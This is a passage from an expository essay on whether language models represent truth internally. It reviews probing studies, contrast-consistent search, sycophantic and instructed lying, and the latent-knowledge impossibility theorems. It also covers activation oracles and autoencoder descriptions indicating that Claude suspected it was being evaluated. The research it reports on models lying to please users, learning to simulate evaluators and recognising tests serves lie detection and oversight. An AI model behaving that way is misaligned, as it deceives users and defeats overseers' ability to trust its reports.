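We can use this formula to work out when a probe trained only on plain statements will fail. Among plain statements, the average activations for true and false ones differ by 2(**t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub>), so a simple probe will point along **t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub>. Among negated statements, the difference is 2(**t**<sub>G</sub> − **t**<sub>P</sub>). Apart from the factor of 2, the gap that the probe finds between true and false negated statements is therefore

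(**t**<sub>G</sub> + **t**<sub>P</sub>) · (**t**<sub>G</sub> − **t**<sub>P</sub>) = |**t**<sub>G</sub>|² − |**t**<sub>P</sub>|²

If the general direction is longer than the polarity-sensitive one, the probe still works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If the polarity-sensitive direction is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true.

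Bürger and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each direction separates true statements from false ones. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one. In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, the general direction had an AUROC of 0.98 on plain and negated statements together. The polarity-sensitive direction was close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The general direction also worked on statements with "and" or "or" and on statements in German, although the probe's training data included none of these. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. A probe based on this approach was also 94% accurate at detecting lies that the models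 produced.

In the table, the polarity-sensitive direction has a positive sign whenever the statement without "not" would be true, which suggests that it is more than a side effect of grammar. A network might classify "Paris is not in France" as false by first representing "Paris is in France" as true and then reversing the result. If so, an early state that seems to represent the negated statement as true would instead correctly represent the clause inside it as true. Geach argued that such a clause needs a truth value even though nobody has asserted it.

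Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a direction might instead represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. This would give the same signs, because Paris is more closely associated with France than with Australia. Statements about cities that texts often mention together with a foreign country could help distinguish truth from association.

### How the signal changes from layer to layer

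Bürger and colleagues mostly studied one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and concentrated on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They used nine tasks:

| Task | What the model has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
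| F1 | One fact and a negation | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of six listed cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece. |
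| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on single facts (F0) separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind. But when Poulis and colleagues applied the F0 probes from layers 4 to 10 to negated statements, the AUROC was close to 0, whereas guessing would give about 0.5. The activations still distinguished true statements from false ones, but the probes had the two groups reversed. Success on single facts therefore doesn't by itself show that the network had computed the statements' truth by those layers. In the middle layers the reversal disappeared, and the F0 probes classified negated statements well.

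They then measured how much of the truth-related variation each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions explained. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was falling.

If these shares reflect the squared lengths of the two directions, they fit the calculation above. The polarity-sensitive direction is longer at first, so probes get negated statements backwards. Around layer 12 the two directions are about equal in length, so an F0 probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. In later layers the general direction is longer, and the probe can separate them. Marks and Tegmark had found the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B using statements about cities. In the early layers, the direction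 from false to true for plain statements was opposite to the one for negated statements. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and eventually aligned.

Poulis and colleagues seem right to conclude that the pair of directions at layer 12 reflects a stage of the computation rather than a fixed way in which models represent truth. Their claim that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity can't be quite right, because a signal that recorded only whether a sentence contains "not" could not separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia". The early signal must also carry some information about Paris and the country, as a mark on the inner clause or a measure of their association would.

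This affects which activation we should ask about. In the Paris example, the activations over the full stop at layers 7 and 20 are different vehicles and may have different contents. Both may distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia", but only the layer 20 activation seems a good candidate for representing the whole statement as true or false.

### Counting and arithmetic

Probes detected truth almost perfectly in the early to middle layers for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts (F0 to F2). They did as well on counts over two cities (F3), probably because the network only had to check whether both cities were in the country. For counts over longer lists and for arithmetic, probes detected truth only in later layers, and often not very well.

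A probe trained on counts over five cities (F4) reached an AUROC of about 0.82 on new examples. A probe trained on counts over two cities scored only 0.57 on the same task, close to chance. To find out why, Poulis and colleagues tried lists of three and four. Most of the drop came with the third city, and longer lists made little difference. This suggests the difficulty begins when the network actually has to count.

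Arithmetic shows a similar pattern. In layer 25, true and false statements were easy to tell apart for sums with one operation but mixed together for sums with two or three. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The truth direction accounted for about 17% of the total variation in the activations for single facts, but on harder tasks its share fell to 1.1% for counts over five cities and 0.5% for sums with three operations.

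These failures have more than one possible explanation. The network may encode the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at positions other than the last token, which Poulis and colleagues did not examine. Or it may never have worked out whether the statement was true. Comparing the probes with the models' answers would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but they did not do this. If a model correctly judged statements that the probes could not, that would mean it had information the probes missed, while if it also failed, that might mean it had never worked out the answer. The harder statements were also longer, so length may have contributed to the failures.

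Even where truth can be read from a model's activations, the direction that separates true from false may differ between kinds of task. Armstrong and colleagues gave small models questions, each with a possible answer, and used fifty questions at a time to find the direction from wrong answers to right ones. They did this for factual reasoning, school biology, and TruthfulQA. The three directions were almost at right angles to one another in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, but partly lined up in Gemma-2-2B. When used to judge whether single answers were correct, such a direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model gave to the answer. The higher score is still far below those for simple facts about cities.

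A network's internal states could be true or false even if probes find separate directions for different subjects. The network could mark arithmetic statements in one way and geographical ones in another, just as a person might write "correct" on one list and put ticks on another. But separate directions make it less certain that "truth" is the right name for what the probes find, because nothing yet shows that the network treats the different marks as equivalent. Poulis and colleagues report that Junteng Liu and colleagues got better results on new tasks in 2024 by training probes on more than 40 datasets. Such a probe may have found something the tasks share, or it may have combined many separate signals.

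### Does it matter what the model is asked?

Most of these experiments give the model a bare statement without asking it anything. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that first asks "Is the following correct?" and ends with "Answer:". For single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the truth directions in the two conditions were almost at right angles. For arithmetic and counting, the directions were more alike in the last layers.

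Some probes also worked on more tasks when the prompt asked for a judgement. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks when the model read bare statements, and 1.0 when the prompt asked for a judgement. A probe trained on two operations transferred poorly with bare statements but reached 0.96 when the prompt asked for a judgement. The probes still had trouble with the harder tasks. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly when probes trained on counting were tested on simple facts, so the effect also depends on the model.

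One explanation is that a network evaluates a statement more fully if the prompt asks it to. But a probe that reads the activation over "Answer:" may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. In one control experiment, different questions produced similar directions even when one asked for "TRUE" or "FALSE" and another for "yes" or "no". The directions therefore aren't tied to one word, though they could still represent an affirmative answer, whether "TRUE" or "yes". In another control, the researchers kept the question but left out the word "Answer", and the direction went back to being much like the one for bare statements, so the question alone was not enough to produce the change.

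Reversing the meanings of "yes" and "no" in the prompt would show whether the direction follows the verdict or the planned answer.

This uncertainty also applies to the interventions by Marks and Tegmark. Their statements came without a question but followed examples labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the model may already have been preparing a label when it reached the full stop. Poulis and colleagues made no interventions. We therefore have good evidence of a readable signal before any output when a model only has to recall a fact. We also have some evidence that the signal affects what the model does next, but only when the prompt sets up a task of labelling simple statements.

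Larger models than these may be able to count five cities while they read the sentence. Models that write out their reasoning can also count in words first, and a probe might then find a clear verdict at the end of that reasoning. But if the verdict appears only then, the model has already produced language.

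## Do these signals track truth, or something that usually goes with it?

A probe trained on true and false statements will use whatever separates them. True statements also tend to sound plausible, to appear often in text and to be what a user hopes to read. If a signal has matched both truth and plausibility in every test so far, it could represent either, which is a practical form of the disjunction problem. Experimenters need to test statements that are true but lack these other properties, or have them but are false, to tell which one the signal represents.

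| What the signal might track | Test case | Reading if it tracks truth | Reading if it tracks the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | "Reno is west of Los Angeles." (true but surprising) | High | Low |
| Frequency in text | "Dortmund is not in Peru." (true but rarely written) | High | Low |
| What the user expects | A true statement, when the user has asked for dishonest ones | High | Low |
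| What a named speaker would say | "This review is positive", about a negative review that Alice thinks is positive | Low | High |
| Consistency with the context | "Paris is in Australia", after a passage about Paris as an Australian port | Low | High |

The test about Reno is informative only if the model knows where Reno is. Otherwise a low reading might come from a truth signal that is wrong, so the experimenter should first check that the model correctly answers a direct question about Reno's location.

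Marks and Tegmark's results suggest that frequency isn't the whole explanation, since their probes for likely text did worse than chance where true statements were unlikely. But frequency may still affect some probes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that the readings of Azaria and Mitchell's probes also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Common belief is harder to rule out, because most people accept most of the facts a model knows. Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate truth from common belief. A better test would use popular myths that the model can correctly identify as myths.

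### Finding truth without labels

Most truth probes learn from labels that people supply, so they might learn what the labellers believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search, a method that uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
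2. Record the model's activation at the end of each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word.
4. Train a probe to give each text a score between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that make the loss as small as possible.

For a single pair, the loss is

*L* = [*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>)]² + [min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)]²

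*p*<sup>+</sup> is the score for the "Yes" text and *p*<sup>−</sup> is the score for the "No" text. Suppose the scores are 0.9 and 0.2. They should add up to 1, so if the "No" score is 0.2, the "Yes" score should be 0.8, and the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The second term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05.

Each term penalizes a different kind of useless probe. A probe that gave every text 0.5 would score 0 on the first term but 0.25 on the second, and one that gave every text 0 would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. To answer a question, the method averages *p*<sup>+</sup> and 1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>, which here gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

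The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale stands for truth, because exactly one of a statement and its negation is false, just as exactly one is true. As a last step, Burns and colleagues used labels from the test data to choose the reading that gave more correct answers, though they also describe how statements joined by "and" could determine the choice instead.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after an adjustment for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Several of the tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, test how well a model understands a text rather than what it knows about the world.

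### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that this loss does not favour truth over other features. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a score of 1 and "No" a score of 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and do the opposite for all other questions. Each pair of scores then adds up to 1 and includes a 0, so the loss is zero. The same holds for any other way of dividing the questions into two groups, and so for any feature that flips within each pair.

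They also proved that reversing any probe's scores on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged. The proof requires a small correction to the original loss formula, which slightly favours low scores. For example, reversing 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02.

These theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe can't sort questions by their number of letters unless the activations encode this in a suitable form. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice, mainly using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

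In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The second experiment added a sentence giving Alice's opinion of the review, randomly chosen as "positive" or "negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word attributed to Alice matched the last word of the prompt.

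Word matching can't explain their third experiment. In the prompt, Alice identified the topics of several texts correctly but always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt then presented a new text without her answer. When that text was about a company, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. So a probe can follow what a named speaker would say, or perhaps the answer that the earlier examples make most likely to come next.

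A language model may well represent both the speaker's view and the facts. Schouten and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues used linear probes on short stories to recover both what the main character believed and what was true in the story. Looking only for consistency gives no basis for choosing between the two.

### Can consistency still help?

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and then adjusts them before probing, to remove prominent features unrelated to knowledge. This is a reasonable answer to the "Banana" and "Shed" examples, but the most prominent feature that remains may not be truth.

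Researchers could also require a truth signal to respect "and", "or" and the inferences that connect statements, as well as consistency between a statement and its negation. This would exclude "Banana", which has no logical relations to anything. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a coherent speaker's beliefs would pass the same tests. Burns suggested in 2022 that there might be only a few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

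Their reply is weaker against a signal that stays the same when the speaker changes. An experimenter can present the same claim with Alice's opinion, with Bob's opposite opinion, and with no speaker. If the signal doesn't change, it represents neither Alice's view nor Bob's. It could still represent the view of a typical writer, which changing the prompt can't remove because it comes from the training text. Testing for that would still require cases such as Reno, where typical writers may be wrong.

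The consistency requirement may also contribute little to the results of contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with a standard one that finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Both may mainly find the most prominent difference within the pairs, which is sometimes a difference in truth.

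### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, returned to labels but used a much wider range of statements. They trained probes on five kinds of truth:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
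| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For all but the ethical examples, the researchers presented each claim as the model's reply to "Please tell me a fact." They averaged the activations over the reply. Every probe separated true from false statements of its own kind almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.95) and also worked well on the other four kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

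Success on fiction is a reason to doubt that the signal tracks truth about the actual world. Frodo never existed, so a strict truth signal should not score "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" higher than a version with a different destination. The signal could still be tracking truth if the sentence is understood as "In the story, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". But the results fit just as well if the signal tracks agreement with the relevant texts, which would also explain the results for empirical facts and definitions.

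### Two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues then tested the probes on two kinds of lying that make truth and expectation come apart.

For sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, the researchers first recorded the model's own answers to science and mathematics questions. They then asked the questions again with a biography in which the user claimed to be an expert and gave a preferred answer. In 8.5% of cases, the model gave up its own answer to agree with the user, and the researchers counted these as lies. In the matching honest cases, the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both groups, so a signal that tracked only the user's expectations could not tell the groups apart.

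In the test of expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Making a false statement was what the user had asked for, so Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies. A probe that tracked truth alone would rank almost every true-false pair in the wrong order and have an AUROC near 0.

| Test | AUROC if the probe tracks truth | AUROC if it tracks the user's expectations | AUROC found |
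|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims of the five kinds | Near 1 | Near 1 | High |
| Sycophantic lying, where the model's original answer was correct | Near 1 | Near 0.5 | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | Near 0 | Near 1 | About 0.55 |

The sycophancy result fits expectation better than truth, but the result for lying on request fits neither. When the user asks for dishonesty, the signal that separated true from false so well in ordinary claims no longer separates them in either direction. The signal may combine truth and expectation, which cancel out under this instruction. Alternatively, the network may evaluate statements differently when playing a role, as it seems to when a prompt asks for a judgement.

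A probe trained only on expectation-inverted lies learned to classify true statements as lies. It partly carried this reversal over to ordinary claims, where its AUROC was about 0.28, below the 0.5 expected by chance. So the two settings share some information about truth, though much less than the ordinary kinds of statement share with one another.

### One general direction or several added together?

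Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of statement and both kinds of lie, and it worked well on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists but that probes trained on one subject fail to find it.

This direction can't track truth alone. The same true statement counts as honest in reply to a request for a fact and as a lie in reply to a request for dishonesty, so a probe that succeeds in both settings must score it comparatively high in one and comparatively low in the other. "Honesty" describes such a signal better than "truth" does. So does "doing what the user asked", though that description doesn't cover sycophancy.

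The probe may also create the general direction itself. Suppose one number in an activation separates true from false claims about geography and is always 0 for arithmetic, and a second number does the reverse. A probe that adds the two will work for both subjects, even if no part of the network ever adds them.

Ying and colleagues found signs of both general and specialised signals. They applied iterative null space projection to all the subjects together and found several directions that worked across subjects. The first classified 85% to 100% of cases correctly, depending on the subject. After removing these directions, they still found others that worked for one subject but were close to chance on the rest. In further tests, they found directions shared by some subjects but not all. They call this range a spectrum, and it would explain why some researchers report a universal truth direction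 while others report separate ones.

They also question a common way of comparing directions. Two probes can point almost at right angles and still classify statements alike, because activations hardly vary along most of the thousands of available dimensions. Their alternative measure is

cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*w*<sub>A</sub>, *w*<sub>B</sub>) = *w*<sub>A</sub><sup>T</sup> Σ *w*<sub>B</sub> / √[(*w*<sub>A</sub><sup>T</sup> Σ *w*<sub>A</sub>)(*w*<sub>B</sub><sup>T</sup> Σ *w*<sub>B</sub>)]

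In this formula, *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are the weights of the two probes, and Σ describes how the activations for the test statements vary together. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. But the result means that the nearly perpendicular truth directions in earlier studies may score statements more similarly than their angles suggest.

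### What further training does to the signal

Ying and colleagues compared models that had only been pre-trained with versions trained further to act as assistants. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths and tested them on sycophantic lies. With the further training, AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Two Qwen models showed a similar change in the directions, but only when the researchers limited the size of the probes' weights more strongly.

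Training that rewards truthful answers could in principle give a model's states the function of tracking truth. But in these models, further training made the signal for ordinary truths less useful for detecting one kind of false answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than models with only pre-training. Learning to agree with users could also have caused the change, rather than the reverse, and their comparison doesn't show which happened.

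### Does a signal that the model doesn't use represent truth?

To find out whether these directions affect answers, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer *a*<sup>+</sup> with that of a wrong answer *a*<sup>−</sup> of the same type, such as another person's name:

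diff = ln *P*(*a*<sup>+</sup>) − ln *P*(*a*<sup>−</sup>)

Adding directions specific to one subject raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Not every subject-specific direction helped, and the one for sycophancy lowered the ratio more than the general direction did. Adding directions mostly changed how confident the model was, and hardly helped when it had already favoured the wrong answer.

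If a network never uses the general direction, most of the theories of content give little reason to say it represents truth. Harding's criteria require use, and on Millikan's account a state gets its content from what it allows its consumer to do. The direction would be like Hofweber and colleagues' tracks in the snow. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction only by what a probe can read from it, and leave open whether it must also affect the output. That definition is sensible for building a lie detector, which can work with such tracks, but it leaves out what would make the state true or false.

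However, the experiment doesn't show that the network never uses the general direction. The researchers added it at every position, including positions before the model had any answer to evaluate. If the direction marks a claim as true, adding it everywhere might make the model more accepting of whatever it is processing, which wouldn't help it choose between two names. Marks and Tegmark shifted only the activations over the statement that the model had to judge. Repeating their experiment with the general direction would be a better test.

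### How premises shift the signal

Schouten and colleagues tested whether truth signals in four models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, take account of what the model has just read. In some examples, a premise describes a picture that the model can't see ("Four children are playing in some water"), and a second sentence, the hypothesis, says that the children are wet. In others, the premises are facts from school science that help answer a question.

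One of their probes was trained on science questions. In Llama-2-7B, its average reading for a hypothesis was 0.50 without premises, 0.78 after premises that supported the hypothesis, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it. Since none of the probe's training examples included premises, the signal must already have been sensitive to context.

That sensitivity can be appropriate, because if the only evidence about a picture is a description of it, a good estimate of whether the children are wet has to depend on the description. But for the same probe, an unrelated premise changed the reading by about 0.90 times as much as the relevant one on average, and a string of random characters changed it by about 1.04 times as much, though neither should have affected it. When the researchers trained a probe of this type on examples that included premises, these figures fell to 0.58 and 0.52, which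 still makes the reading a noisy measure of truth at best.

A model's treatment of a premise might depend on whether the text asserts it or on the model's own estimate of whether it is true. Schouten and colleagues compared the same premises when the text labeled them correct and when it labeled them incorrect. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the version trained to follow instructions depended more on what the text asserted than the version with only pre-training. This makes consistency with the context a serious alternative to truth as an explanation of these signals in assistants. If "Paris is in Australia" gets a high reading after a passage about Australian ports, the signal may reflect what follows from the passage.

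The same study has some of the best evidence that a network uses a truth direction when processing text. In Llama-2-13B, the researchers shifted the activations for a premise towards "false" and then measured the reading for the hypothesis along the same direction. Readings for hypotheses that the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, while those for hypotheses it contradicted rose. If the shift had simply spread to later words, both groups would have fallen. The network seems to have used the premise's position along this direction to determine the hypothesis's position.

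We would expect a representation of truth to play this sort of role, which doesn't depend on the words the model produces, but we would expect the same of a representation of "true according to this text". A test with premises that contradict what the model has learned could help distinguish the two.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a signal represented only the answer a model was about to give, it would be wrong whenever the answer was wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this by starting prompts with several incorrectly answered questions, which might lead a model to answer incorrectly too. These examples had little effect on most of the models. But the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model built for answering questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

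The probe was therefore detecting something other than the planned answer. UnifiedQA has an encoder that processes the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, and the probe used activations from the encoder. The bad examples may have affected mainly the decoder. That fits Feng and colleagues' finding that a model's internal record of who lives where persisted when the model was told to answer the opposite.

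However, Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Long and colleagues, which found that when a prompt tells a model to deceive, truth probes track the instructed answer instead of the facts. The conflict with other findings may depend on whether the instruction comes before the statement, which activations the probe reads, or whether the probe recovers what a text says or evaluates whether it is true. Until researchers vary these one at a time, we can't assume that a model has a true internal state when it gives a false answer.

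In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used long conversations to pressure models from October 2025 and February 2026 into giving up well-known facts. Some models accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends should trust each other. Some of the newer models held out longer, but no fact withstood every line of attack. Sokol and colleagues examined only what the models wrote, which they note doesn't reveal what the models represent internally. Researchers could use a probe to measure how a model internally evaluates "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" before and after it gives in. If the probe's score stayed low, the model would have changed its answer without changing its evaluation of the claim.

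### Can training make a model report what it knows?

Developers would have less need for probes if they could train a model to say what it takes to be true. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a common approach to such training can't guarantee success. They use "latent knowledge" to mean knowledge about things that the people asking can't observe.

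They distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if no other answer is more probable according to the model's own picture of the world:

Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *ŷ* | observations) for every alternative *ŷ*

Here *Y* is what the question asks about, *y* is the model's answer, and Pr<sub>A</sub> gives the probabilities the model assigns. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman makes an honest decision that isn't truthful.

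Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether programs are correct, and reward it when its judgement matches theirs. They train it only on programs they can judge perfectly. The model might learn to report whether a program is correct, or what the engineers would conclude. Both policies earn full reward on every training example. Their answers differ only when a program contains an error too subtle for the engineers to find. If the training method isn't biased towards either policy, it may produce the second one, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator.

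The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Feedback depends on what the model does, not on its internal states.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some in other circumstances.
- The training method is indifferent between models that perform optimally in training.
- The model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that a question means the same to both.

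The first theorem shows only that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, so "impossibility" here means that success is never certain. A second, stronger theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that earns the maximum reward will be an evaluation simulator. This formalizes the earlier worry about raters who approve false answers that sound right.

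Neither theorem covers reading activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on feedback from interpretability methods. But a probe trained on human labels has a similar ambiguity. If the labellers are right about every statement in the training data, "true" and "what the labellers would call true" fit the labels equally well.

For probes, at least, researchers can deliberately create cases where the truth differs from the opinions of the people who labelled the training data. They could train a probe on labels from pupils who think Sydney is Australia's capital, then test it on capitals that the model gets right and the pupils get wrong. If the probe's outputs matched the model's correct answers rather than the pupils' mistakes, the probe would not be tracking the pupils' opinions.

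## When activations are translated into sentences, what is it that is true or false?

A probe produces a number whose meaning the experimenter has chosen in advance. An activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, produces whole sentences, so its output can include things that nobody thought to look for. But a sentence about an activation can be false, and perhaps the activation itself can be too. These are different errors that are easy to confuse.

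### Asking about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An experimenter could use such an oracle on the Paris example as follows:

1. Run the target model on "The city of Paris is in Australia." and record the activation over the full stop.
2. Give the oracle a prompt that contains the layer number, a placeholder token and a question, such as "Is this statement true?".
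3. While the oracle processes the prompt, add the recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

In the third step, the oracle's activation *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

where *v* is the recorded activation and ‖*v*‖ is its length. The formula gives the added part the same length as *h*, whichever layer *v* came from.

Each oracle started as a copy of the model whose activations it would describe. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and requests to predict the words before or after an activation. They then tested oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.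 In a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The secret words were not in the prompts, so the oracle can't have found them just by recovering the input.

One training question was "Is this statement true?", and the correct answer was determined by whether the statement was true, not by how the target model evaluated it. An oracle could learn to recover the words "Paris" and "Australia" from the activation and then use its own knowledge of geography to answer "no", even if the target model had not evaluated the statement at all. If the target model had wrongly accepted the statement, training would even have penalised the oracle for reporting that it had. So an oracle that answers correctly about where Paris is may still be a poor guide to the activation.

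### Two questions about Paris

Suppose the activation over the full stop does represent the statement as true or as false. We can then ask whether the activation is right about the world, and whether a description of the activation is true.

| | The activation represents "Paris is in Australia" as false, so it is right about the world | The activation represents "Paris is in Australia" as true, so it is wrong about the world |
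|---|---|---|
| **The description is true of the activation** | "The model takes the statement to be false." | "The model takes the statement to be true." |
| **The description is false of the activation** | "The model takes the statement to be true." | "The model takes the statement to be false." |

In the bottom right cell, the model is wrong about Paris, and the description is wrong about the model's activations, so the mistake about Paris doesn't show up in the description. Anyone who scores a verbaliser by comparing its answers with an atlas will count this case as a success. To measure whether descriptions are true of activations, we need cases where we have independent evidence that the model is wrong about something.

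### From activation to text and back

An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for what activations represent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the answer key with a round trip. Working at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, they started with two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to produce the original activation. The error is the squared distance between the two:

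error = ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

AR(*z*) is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors. The researchers first scale all activations to the same length, so only their directions matter.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

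If always guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.8 and the reconstructions gave 0.24, the fraction would be 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This objective doesn't require the description to be in English or even to mean anything, so the two copies could develop a private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with unmodified copies, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this training, the fraction of variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty kept the verbaliser's choice of words close to what it had been after training on the summaries. The descriptions read as English because of the summaries and the penalty. Because the summaries described texts, the verbaliser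 first learned to describe what a model had read rather than how the model had interpreted it.

### What we can check

Some claims in the descriptions are easy to check against the input, and some of those are false. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description of an activation from a rhyme about a rabbit quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions usually fit the theme. For example, if a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who isn't in the text. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes rather than relying on single details.

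We can't check claims about the model's beliefs this way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems that developers use to measure coding ability. On 26% of its problems, the descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs that Claude thought it was being evaluated. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. In real conversations, it was below 1%.

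As with Paris, we know what the world is like and have to find out what the activation represents. Claude was being evaluated, so if its activations represented that, they were right. The uncertainty is about the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they cannot observe Claude's beliefs, but they found that making the test prompts more realistic reduced the signs of suspicion. This suggests the descriptions respond to something relevant in the activations. But activations that represented only how artificial a prompt looked would have produced the same result.

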